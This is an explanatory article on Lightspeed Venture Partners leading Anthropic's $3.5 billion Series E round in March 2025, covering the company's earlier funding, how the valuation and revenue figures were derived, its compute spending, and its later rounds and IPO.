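# Lightspeed Venture Partners and Anthropic's Series E Funding Round of March 2025

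## Anthropic's funding and Lightspeed's first investment, 2021 to 2024

On 3 March 2025, Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised $3.5 billion from investors. Data Center Dynamics reported that the venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners led the deal, which valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The deal is called Series E because it was the fifth in a lettered sequence of share sales that began in 2021. Anthropic had previously received more than $13 billion in cash and pledges, most of it from Amazon and Google, which also sell Anthropic computing power.

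Former employees of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, had been its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write text and computer code.

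Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, Anthropic gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect some of the directors.

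Anthropic needed money from the start. Members of its founding team had worked on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and compute (the chips, data centres and cloud services that train and run AI models). A company that acts on this finding has to pay for a larger training run for each new model before that model has earned anything. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it said the money would go to "computationally-intensive research".

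### How a venture round works

Suppose a hypothetical company has 8 million shares, and its founder owns half of them. She and a venture firm agree that the company is worth $40 million before the investment. This pre-money valuation sets the share price at $5. The company then creates 2 million new shares and sells them for $10 million, which brings its value to $50 million, the post-money valuation. The new investors own 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%. The founder still has 4 million shares, but her stake has fallen from 50% to 40%, which is called dilution. Her shares are worth $20 million both before and after the round.

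Several investors usually share a round. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms and usually puts in the most money, here perhaps $6 million, and the others invest the remaining $4 million on the same terms. They buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the founder's ordinary shares lack, most importantly the right to get their money back first. If the company does badly and a buyer pays only $10 million for it, the new investors collect all of it and the founder gets nothing. If a buyer pays $200 million, they typically convert their preferred shares to ordinary ones and take 20% of the price, or $40 million. Headline valuations therefore somewhat overstate a company's worth, because they multiply all its shares, including ordinary ones, by the price paid for preferred shares.

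Some investors instead lend money through a convertible note, a loan that can later turn into shares in the company, often at a price that depends on the next funding round. The company gets the cash immediately, without first having to agree on a valuation with the investors.

### Series A to D

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million Series A in May 2021. Other backers were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the investor James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million Series B in 2022. Two of his close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic said it had around 40 people at the time of the Series B.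 FTX collapsed that November. Anthropic did not name a conventional venture capital firm among its investors in either round.

Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million Series C in May 2023. Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures also invested, as did Menlo Ventures, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic secures 450M in Series C funding from Google Salesforce and others*. Anthropic announced that Yasmin Razavi, a Spark partner, had joined its board. The valuation is less certain. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, repeated a claim by insiders in *AI startup Anthropic completes $450 million Series C funding* (2023) that Anthropic had secured $300 million that March at a pre-money valuation of $4.1 billion. If the full $450 million was raised on those terms, the post-money valuation was about $4.55 billion.

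*Anthropic to Raise $750 Million in Menlo Ventures-Led Deal* (Heeter, Gardizy and Mascarenhas, December 2023) is a better source and is consistent with this figure. It reported talks on a Series D that would value Anthropic at $15 billion before the new money, and said this was more than three times the valuation that spring, which must therefore have been below $5 billion.

The talks ended at a valuation above $15 billion, but accounts differ on whether the final figure was pre-money or post-money. Reuters' *Anthropic seeking to raise $750 million in funding round* (2023) cites a source who said the valuation was $18.4 billion before the round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $750 Million, Led by Menlo Ventures* (2023) gives "as much as $18.4 billion" without specifying which kind of valuation it was. OODA Loop described the new funding as lifting the valuation to $18.4 billion,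 which suggests a post-money figure. The difference is small, since $750 million bought about 3.9% of the company if the figure was pre-money and 4.1% if it was post-money.

Unusually, Menlo led this round through a special purpose vehicle, an entity that pools money from outside backers for a single investment. According to OODA Loop, Menlo pushed for the round because it wanted a bigger stake before a larger round that might follow later in 2024, once Anthropic's revenue had grown. No larger venture round took place that year, and the next one was the Series E.

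### Amazon and Google

Venture firms supplied less than half of the money. Google was the first large cloud company to invest, with $300 million. Data Center Dynamics dates this investment to 2022, while Silicon Republic's *Anthropic to raise $2bn at a $60bn valuation, sources say* (2025) dates it to 2023 and adds that Google got a 10% stake, which would imply a valuation of about $3 billion. In October 2023 Google agreed to invest another $2 billion, with $500 million immediately and the rest over time. A further $1 billion followed in January 2025.

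In September 2023, Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic, and in late 2024 it doubled the commitment to $8 billion. Anthropic had about 160 employees at the time of the first commitment, according to 财联社's *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service. Amazon records the entire $8 billion as convertible notes, which are debt until they convert into equity, in its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Press accounts, however, often describe the first payment as the purchase of a minority stake. Amazon paid $1.25 billion in the third quarter of 2023, $2.75 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and $1.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024, with the remaining $2.7 billion to follow by the end of 2025.

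Amazon had lent Anthropic $5.3 billion by the end of 2024 and estimated that the notes were then worth $13.8 billion, a large paper gain. It had no market price to use, so it based the estimate on recent share sales and "anticipated securities offerings", among other things. The figure may therefore already reflect some expectation of the Series E.

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Valuation, where reported |
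|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A, led by Jaan Tallinn | $124 million | |
| 2022 | Series B, led by Sam Bankman-Fried | $580 million | |
| 2022 or early 2023 | Google | $300 million | about $3 billion, if it bought 10% |
| May 2023 | Series C, led by Spark Capital | $450 million | $4.1 billion pre-money |
| 2023 | Two Asian telecom companies | $100 million | |
| September 2023 to March 2024 | Amazon, convertible notes | $4 billion | |
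| October 2023 | Google, partly in later instalments | $2 billion | |
| Early 2024 | Series D, led by Menlo Ventures | $750 million | about $18 billion |
| Late 2024 | Amazon, convertible notes, $2.7 billion of it due in 2025 | $4 billion | |
| January 2025 | Google | $1 billion | |

These sums total $13.3 billion, of which Amazon and Google account for $11.3 billion, or 85%. (Google also took part in the Series C. If its first $300 million belonged to that round, the table counts that money twice and the share rises to 87%.) Some of this money was pledged but not yet paid. By the end of 2024, Amazon had paid $5.3 billion and Google between $0.8 billion and $2.3 billion, depending on how many of its instalments had arrived. Counting only cash received by then, the two companies had supplied between 75% and 79% of Anthropic's funding.

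Anthropic was also a customer of both Amazon and Google. As part of the Amazon deal, it agreed to make Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), its primary cloud provider and to train its future models on Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips. It had also named Google Cloud its "preferred cloud provider". Some of the money Amazon lent to Anthropic therefore returned to Amazon as AWS revenue when Anthropic paid for computing time. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic gets another 750 million injection from Menlo Ventures* pointed out that such deals were attractive to the cloud companies because they could earn from the purchases straight away and from the investment later. It is hard to tell how much money returned to Amazon this way, because its quarterly report discloses the notes and mentions a commercial arrangement for AWS services, including the use of its chips, but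 gives no figure for the arrangement.

The arrangement still gave Anthropic compute, which it needed and would have spent much of the money on anyway, but it left the company less free to choose among compute suppliers. In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Google's partnership with Anthropic and decided that it did not qualify for an investigation, because it would not give Google's parent company, Alphabet, "material influence" over Anthropic.

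### Lightspeed before the Series E

Like other venture capital firms, Lightspeed invests other people's money and keeps part of the profit. It had no cloud business that could gain from its investment in Anthropic. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Lightspeed in the Series E, describes it as a multi-stage firm, meaning that it invests in companies both when they are new and when they are large and close to a stock market listing. It also invests in competing companies. *Lightspeed's continuation fund* (Dina, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Lightspeed also held a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

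Lightspeed's contact with Anthropic began in January 2023. Anthropic then had fewer than 100 employees, no public product and no revenue, according to Mhatre, Chahal and Duesterhoeft (2025), in *Lightspeed Announces Lead Investment in Anthropic’s $3.5B Series E Financing*. These three Lightspeed partners handled the investment and were writing on the day the firm announced its largest commitment to Anthropic, so they had good reason to make the early contact sound prescient. But the details are plausible. A staff of under 100 fits between the roughly 40 employees at the Series B and the 160 when Amazon invested, and Anthropic was presenting Claude as a product by May 2023.

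Mhatre and colleagues also write that Lightspeed supported Anthropic throughout the following two years, though it invested about a year into that period. Lightspeed's portfolio page, *Anthropic*, lists the investment as Series D, made in 2024, which means that the firm did not invest in the Series C of May 2023. Mhatre and colleagues give no reason for the wait. A company's share price rises between two rounds by a factor of roughly the later pre-money valuation divided by the earlier post-money one, here about $18 billion over $4.55 billion. Lightspeed therefore paid about four times as much per share as Spark had roughly nine months earlier. By then Anthropic was a less speculative investment, with a product on sale and commitments from both Amazon and Google.

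Lightspeed does not give the size of this first investment on its portfolio page or in the 2025 announcement. The Series D investors together bought about 4% of Anthropic, and Menlo led the round, so Lightspeed's share in early 2024 was probably well under 4%.

### The position in December 2024

In April 2024, Bessemer Venture Partners, another firm that backed Anthropic, warned in a memo that it could lose some or all of its money if the company missed its targets, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Anthropic's sales were growing and had reached a rate of about $1 billion a year by the end of 2024, according to Lightspeed's *Deepening Our Partnership with Anthropic*, but its costs were higher. Even in the third quarter of 2025, Dina reports, Anthropic took in only 68 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power, not counting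 salaries or any other expense.

Since the large Amazon and Google deals of autumn 2023, Anthropic had closed only one venture-led round, the $750 million Series D, which was less than a tenth of what Amazon alone had pledged. Amazon, which was both a lender to Anthropic and its main supplier of compute, was due to provide its remaining $2.7 billion during 2025. A venture firm would want a good price and preferred stock, but it had no chips to sell, and Anthropic could spend the firm's money with any supplier.

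## The talks, the terms and the press reports, January to March 2025

On 7 January 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was close to raising $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion, with Lightspeed leading the round. Bloomberg, Reuters and CNBC soon published the same terms, all from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Funding at $60 Billion Value* (2025) cites two people familiar with the talks who said the $60 billion included the new money, making the pre-money valuation $58 billion. Bloomberg also reported that Menlo Ventures expected to invest again. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

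Reports differed on Amazon's part in the round. Amazon had so far paid only $1.3 billion of its second $4 billion pledge in convertible notes. In *AI startup Anthropic to raise $2 billion at $60 billion valuation*, a Reuters report, Tong, Hu and Sriram (2025) added the whole pledge to the $2 billion and reported $6 billion in new funding. They also reported that the $4 billion in notes would convert into shares through this round. Bloomberg's source said only that some of the unpaid remainder could arrive as part of the fundraising. Bloomberg's account fits Amazon's payments better, since a note cannot convert before the lender has handed over the money.

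A valuation of $60 billion put Anthropic between its two best-funded American rivals. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at $157 billion, and Elon Musk's xAI had raised $6 billion in December at a reported valuation of more than $40 billion. AI startups took in nearly half of all US venture capital in 2024, according to PitchBook data that Tong and colleagues cite.

### DeepSeek and a larger round

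Later in January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. According to VentureBeat, R1 reportedly matched the abilities of American systems at a fraction of the cost. This was awkward for Anthropic, which was raising money largely to pay for more compute. If a competitor could get similar results cheaply, the expensive models might not stay ahead long enough to earn back what they cost. Stock market investors took the possibility seriously, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

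On 24 February the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's round had grown to $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation, and that MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was in talks to take part. The same day, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that lets developers choose how long it works on a question, and Claude Code, a tool that carries out programming tasks. Anthropic announced the completed round on 3 March, with the same amount and valuation the Journal had reported.

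Anthropic's pre-money valuation in March was $58 billion ($61.5 billion minus the $3.5 billion raised), the same as in January. The post-money valuation was $1.5 billion higher because Anthropic raised $1.5 billion more than the amount discussed in January. If the number of existing shares had not changed, investors in March paid the same price per share as the one under discussion in January, and bought 5.7% of the company instead of 3.3%.

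Anthropic seems to have raised its target because of strong demand, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025). Durán, in *Anthropic raises $5.6b as valuation triples* (the title is in Australian dollars), likewise reported that investors had wanted more shares than were on offer. Anthropic sold more shares instead of raising the price. It may have preferred the cash or been unwilling to reopen a price already settled with Lightspeed. The DeepSeek scare did not reduce the price or size of the round.

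### The investors

Anthropic named eight investors besides Lightspeed in its announcement. At least three had invested before, namely Salesforce Ventures, Menlo Ventures and Bessemer. *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) confirms Menlo's earlier investment, and Durán describes Bessemer as an existing investor.

| Investor | What it is | Earlier investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
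| Bessemer Venture Partners | Venture capital firm | Yes |
| Cisco Investments | Investment arm of Cisco, which makes networking equipment | None announced |
| D1 Capital Partners | Hedge fund | None announced |
| Fidelity Management & Research Company | Manager of Fidelity's investment funds | None announced |
| General Catalyst | Venture capital firm | None announced |
| Jane Street | Firm that trades securities with its own money | Bought shares from FTX's estate in 2024 |
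| Menlo Ventures | Venture capital firm | Series C and Series D |
| Salesforce Ventures | Investment arm of the business software company Salesforce | Series C |

An investor marked "None announced" may already have owned Anthropic shares. Anthropic did not always name every investor in a round, and a firm could also buy shares from an existing shareholder, as Jane Street did.

Still, the list shows how Anthropic's sources of money had widened since 2021, when its named backers were mostly a few wealthy individuals and a non-profit. Hedge funds and mutual fund managers usually buy shares in listed companies, and they tend to invest in private ones when a listing is at least imaginable. Several of the newer investors soon invested again. Anthropic (2025) named Fidelity as a co-leader of its next round, the Series F of September 2025, and listed D1 and General Catalyst among that round's significant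 investors. Institutional Investor reports that D1 later also invested in OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

Anthropic's list of eight investors was incomplete, since it said they invested "among other new and existing investors". Notable Capital, a venture capital firm, was very probably one of the others. *2025 Notable Year in Review* (2025) includes Anthropic among the firm's eight new investments of that year but does not name the round. It also includes a Series F at $183 billion, which can only be Anthropic's, in a list of "up rounds", meaning rounds in which a company sells shares at a higher price than before. Notable therefore seems to have owned shares before the Series F in September, and the Series E was the only lettered round Anthropic had announced that year by then. Notable may instead have bought shares from another shareholder, but this is less likely.

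It is less clear whether MGX invested in the round. Anthropic did not name it in March 2025, and neither did Lightspeed's lawyers at Fenwick, who listed the same eight investors and also mentioned unnamed others. The talks did not necessarily fail, because MGX could have been one of those others if it preferred to avoid publicity. MGX co-led Anthropic's Series G in February 2026, and Anthropic listed it among the significant investors in its May 2026 round. By then Anthropic had been through a dispute over whether to accept money from the Gulf states.

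### Lightspeed's $1 billion

Accounts of the round often state that Lightspeed invested $1 billion, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Fenwick's notice gives this figure. Mhatre and colleagues, the Lightspeed partners who handled the deal, wrote only that their firm was "the largest investor in the round".

Bloomberg reported the $1 billion figure, and other outlets then gave it without attribution. VentureBeat wrote that Lightspeed had led "with a $1 billion contribution", and Durán wrote that it had "invested USD1 billion". Both articles cite Bloomberg for Anthropic's revenue. If they also took the $1 billion figure from Bloomberg, it has only one independent source.

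Bloomberg's figure of about $1 billion is plausible. If Lightspeed invested that much, the remaining $2.5 billion came from at least eight other investors, an average of no more than about $310 million each, and Lightspeed could easily have been the largest investor. But the same would be true if it had invested $700 million. From the March 2025 evidence, we can say only that Bloomberg reported an investment of about $1 billion.

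On that figure, Lightspeed supplied 29% of the round and received 1.6% of Anthropic, in addition to any shares it still held from the Series D. Leading the round gave it far too few shares to control the company.

### The price and the dilution

Together, the Series E investors bought 5.7% of Anthropic ($3.5 billion divided by $61.5 billion). Someone who had owned 10% before the round owned about 9.4% afterwards.

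The dilution may have been greater if Amazon's notes converted at the same time, as Tong and colleagues expected. If Amazon converted the $1.3 billion it had paid under its second pledge at the Series E price, and the $61.5 billion valuation counts those shares, the new shares would total $4.8 billion and earlier shareholders' stakes would have shrunk by 7.8% instead of 5.7%. Notes often convert at a discount, which would increase the dilution further. The new investors would hold 5.7% in each case.

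The price per share had roughly tripled since the Series D. That round valued Anthropic at $18.4 billion to $19.2 billion after the investment, depending on which account is right. The Series E valued it at $58 billion before the new investment, 3.0 to 3.2 times as much. Lightspeed's own Series D shares had therefore roughly tripled on paper, at a price Lightspeed had itself negotiated.

The $61.5 billion valuation calls for some caution because a lead investor that already owns shares gains on them when it agrees to a high price, and can report that gain to its own investors. Lightspeed's incentive to agree to a high price was weakened because it was also a large buyer, and every increase meant fewer shares for its new money. D1, General Catalyst and others with no announced earlier stake accepted the same price.

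The announcements leave out most of the other terms, including the rights attached to the new preferred stock. Anthropic also did not announce a board seat for Lightspeed, although it had announced one for Spark Capital after the Series C.

### Anthropic's revenue in early 2025

Whether $61.5 billion was a reasonable price depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, which the company did not publish at the time. Reporters relied on leaked figures for run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $100 million in a month has a run-rate of $1.2 billion, even if it sold far less over the previous twelve months.

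Bloomberg and Reuters reported in January that Anthropic's annual revenue run-rate was about $875 million. VentureBeat, citing people familiar with Anthropic's finances, reported that it had reached $1 billion by December 2024, ten times the level of a year earlier. Bloomberg later reported that it had grown by another 30% in the first two months of 2025, which would bring VentureBeat's figure to about $1.3 billion.

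The first two figures may differ only because Bloomberg's source, who said that Anthropic was "recently" at $875 million, had slightly older numbers. A company growing tenfold in a year grows by about 21% a month, and at that pace it takes only about three weeks to get from $875 million to $1 billion.

Anthropic's 2026 stock market filings can be used to check the leaked figures. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) cites Reuters' account of a draft prospectus, in which revenue rose roughly twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion. That implies about $380 million for 2024. The leaked run-rates give a similar figure if we assume that the run-rate rose from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024, growing by the same factor each month. Revenue for the year is then the area under that curve, ($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln 10,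 or about $390 million.

Later reporting also supports the figures for early 2025, which may even have been too low. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports revenue of $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025. Fortune (2026) gives $787 million for the second quarter, which leaves about $410 million for the first. A run-rate that rose from $1 billion to $1.3 billion by the end of February and kept growing at that pace in March would have produced only about $310 million in the first quarter. Sales may have jumped in March, after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, or the leaked run-rates may have left out some revenue that Anthropic's accountants later counted.

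The choice of revenue figure makes an enormous difference to how expensive the round looks:

| Revenue measure | Amount | $61.5 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of 2024, implied by the draft prospectus | about $380 million | about 160 |
| Run-rate reported on 7 January 2025 | $875 million | 70 |
| Run-rate in December 2024 | $1 billion | 62 |
| Run-rate at the end of February 2025 | about $1.3 billion | 47 |
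| First quarter of 2025, times four | about $1.65 billion | 37 |
| Whole of 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | 13 |

VentureBeat's own multiple was 58, down from about 150 a year before. It did not show its calculation, but it may have divided the $58 billion pre-money valuation by the December run-rate of $1 billion. The earlier multiple matches the $15 billion valuation under discussion in December 2023 divided by a run-rate of $100 million. Using the newer revenue figure in the same article would have given a multiple in the forties.

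### Was Anthropic worth it?

VentureBeat argued that the price was defensible. It noted that software companies typically trade at 10 to 20 times revenue, far below Anthropic's multiple, but said this comparison suits slow-growing companies. Investors in Anthropic were paying for future revenue, and a very high multiple can soon look ordinary if a company grows tenfold in a year.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the growth continuing, and the percentage growth that justifies a high multiple had slowed by early 2025. Revenue rose 30% in two months, or about 14% a month, against 21% a month in 2024. VentureBeat wrote that growth had "accelerated further", which was true only of the dollars added each month. At 14% a month, revenue would still rise almost fivefold in a year.

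Mhatre and colleagues made a different case for the investment. They expected most of the value in AI to go to the companies with the most capable models, and thought that whoever first sold reliable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) could redefine whole industries. They conceded that such capabilities "can rapidly become commoditized" if the leaders stop innovating. R1 mattered for the price because, if competitors could catch up cheaply within months, Anthropic would have to keep paying for new models just to keep its customers.

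Another reason for doubt was that Anthropic was not yet profitable, as SiliconANGLE pointed out. VentureBeat called profitability "a distant goal" and asked whether the sector was in a bubble. Later filings show an operating loss of $2.1 billion for the first half of 2025, Nolan reports, which means Anthropic spent about $2.75 for every dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's customer base was also less secure than the announcement made it seem. Anthropic named many customers, including Pfizer, Zoom and the coding startups Cursor and Replit, and wrote that Novo Nordisk, a drug maker, had cut the time to write a clinical study report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes. But according to Almazora, two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of the largest had no long-term contract and could leave at any time.

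On sales alone, the optimists were right within the year. The March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at about 13 times the revenue it went on to earn in 2025, within VentureBeat's normal range for software companies. But few software companies in that range lose more than $8 billion a year from operations, as Anthropic did in 2025.

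## Computing power and Lightspeed's return, March 2025 to November 2026

When Anthropic announced the Series E, it said it would use the money to develop new AI systems, expand its compute, deepen its research in mechanistic interpretability and alignment, and speed up its expansion abroad. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, and alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Anthropic did not say how much of the $3.5 billion would go to each use, and it did not name a supplier or a number of chips. Outsiders also cannot trace the money to particular chips, because investors' money mixes with a company's revenue.

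Anthropic's later accounts allow a rough guess at how it spent the Series E money. Compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, or 58%, according to Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, which cites Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus. If Anthropic spent the Series E money in the same proportions, about $2 billion went to compute and $1.5 billion to everything else, from salaries to foreign offices. The research share is harder to guess because interpretability and alignment researchers use compute too.

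### How long the money lasted

In March 2025 the best-known part of Anthropic's compute plans was Project Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips that Amazon had announced in December 2024. Amazon was building it and Anthropic would pay to use it, so the Series E did not have to cover construction. Dario Amodei had said in a 2024 interview that some models then in training cost about $1 billion each, and that the cost could reach $10 billion or more within about three years. At those costs, the $3.5 billion Series E would have paid for three or four of the $1 billion models, or about a third of a $10 billion one.

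Anthropic was already spending far more than it earned. Dina reports an operating loss of $2.98 billion for 2024. The compute bill that year was about $2.4 billion, a third of the 2025 figure and more than six times Anthropic's 2024 revenue.

Anthropic's compute costs averaged about $611 million a month in 2025, so the Series E would have covered 5.7 months at that rate. But costs rose quickly during the year. They were $4.381 billion for the first nine months, according to Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies. Sacra cites Anthropic's amended S-1, which the company filed with the US securities regulator before its stock market listing. That leaves about $2.95 billion for the last three months. At the earlier rate, the Series E would have lasted about seven months, from March until around the end of September. It would have lasted less than four months at the later rate.

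This calculation leaves out what customers paid. Anthropic's revenue for the same nine months was $2.545 billion, and its operations used about $2 billion in cash, according to Sacra. The Series E could have covered that shortfall with $1.5 billion left over. By either measure, the money could have lasted until Anthropic closed its next round in September 2025.

Much of Anthropic's compute spending went to Amazon. The Where's Your Ed At newsletter article *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* cited sources who knew the billing and put Anthropic's AWS spending at $2.66 billion through September 2025. That would be about 61% of the compute expense in the S-1, though a bill and the matching expense are not always recorded in the same month. The article also reported that the AWS bill exceeded Anthropic's estimated revenue, and the revenue reported in the S-1, $2.545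 billion, was also lower than the bill.

### Venture money and cloud money

Anthropic could spend Lightspeed's money as it liked, but Amazon's investment was part of a wider deal. According to 财联社, Anthropic agreed to use AWS and to offer Claude to AWS customers. Amazon could therefore profit even if its stake in Anthropic did badly, whereas Lightspeed could profit only if the shares rose.

By November 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, $8 billion in convertible notes and $10 billion in preferred stock. Anthropic had promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over the following years, about six times what Amazon had invested.

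Amazon later offered Anthropic a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* reports that Amazon also committed a further $25 billion of equity in April 2026, only part of it upfront.

Supplier finance is attractive to a company that would buy the compute anyway, but it carries risks, which Anthropic set out in its S-1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute but also compete with it. They could keep scarce capacity for their own products and learn from Anthropic's orders how its business is doing, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, partly to reduce its dependence on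 any one supplier.

Funding rounds like the Series E make such switching easier, but Anthropic had already agreed to train its models on Amazon's chips, and $3.5 billion was too little to build an alternative to the large cloud companies.

### The later rounds and the IPO

Anthropic's funding rounds soon made the Series E look small:

| Date | Event | Amount raised | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
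| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | IPO and private placement | $119.5 billion | about $1.5 trillion, fully diluted |

The Series H total includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Financial investors therefore supplied at most $50 billion of the round.

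The last row combines two sales. In Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. On 17 November, two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Anthropic then raised both the number of shares and the price, whereas in the Series E it had met strong demand by selling more shares at the same price.

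Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the IPO closed. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven make chips, sell computing power or both, so suppliers still provided more than a fifth of the money.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Before its IPO, then, the company had consumed only about $10 billion more than it earned. The Series E was 2.5% of the money raised but equal to about a third of that $10 billion, and it arrived while the company was still using up its cash.

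### Compute contracts

Most of the later money stands behind contracts for future compute. The largest known ones are these:

| Supplier or arrangement | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
| Equipment leases tied to Broadcom | about $161.2 billion |
| Anthropic Direct, data centres that partners run for Anthropic | $125.2 billion over five years, before interest |

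财联社 gives the figures for Google and Amazon, Dina those for Microsoft and Broadcom, and Forlini those for SpaceX and Anthropic Direct. The figures come from different versions of the prospectus, so adding them up would not give a reliable total. Dina reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in spending described in the draft prospectus either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of how much compute Anthropic used.

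On 2 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Forlini had counted $542 billion to $567 billion in the S-1 that Anthropic filed a week earlier, while Mowshowitz had counted roughly $800 billion. Much of the apparent increase of more than $300 billion over Forlini's count therefore comes from which contracts each writer included, rather than from new contracts signed that week.

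The Series E amounts to about 0.4% of the $895.4 billion in commitments. Anthropic received the Series E money at once, while the payments run until 2045, and about $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or comes with a right to terminate, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). But the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A fairer comparison is with the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. The Series E would cover 5% of that, or about 18 days of payments.

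Anthropic could afford the first year of these commitments. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, before the IPO brought in well over $100 billion more. Paying for the following years depends on sales. According to Sacra, Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of the commitments to fall due before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

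Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from 68 cents in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, though it had been $2.08 the quarter before. The figure fell mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which also turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That purchase alone exceeded the $3.5 billion Anthropic had raised in the Series E. Its total compute bill for the quarter was $9.863 billion, which is equivalent to spending the whole Series E about every 33 days.

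### The size of Lightspeed's stake

Lightspeed kept buying Anthropic shares as the price rose. It co-led the Series F in September 2025 with Fidelity, behind the lead investor ICONIQ. By November 2026 it had invested more than $3 billion according to 财联社, and more than $3.5 billion according to 钛媒体, a Chinese technology news site. The two figures are compatible because both are minimums.

At the IPO price, Lightspeed's Anthropic stock was worth about $25 billion, according to CNBC figures that Dina cites. That is seven or eight times what it had invested. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reported that at least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their money. Lightspeed's overall multiple was lower because it invested most of its money during or after the Series E.

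Reuters instead described the stake as more than 2% of the company, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert*. Whether this agrees with CNBC depends on how one counts Anthropic's shares. Amazon's holding of 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6%, implies that about 13.3 billion shares existed after the IPO. A fully diluted count adds shares that may be issued later, such as when employees exercise stock options. Dina's fully diluted value of $1.6 trillion at $88.91 a share implies about 18 billion shares.

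At $83 a share, $25 billion equals about 300 million shares. That is 2.3% of the existing shares, which fits Reuters' figure, but only 1.7% of the fully diluted count. The two reports on Lightspeed are therefore consistent if Reuters counted existing shares.

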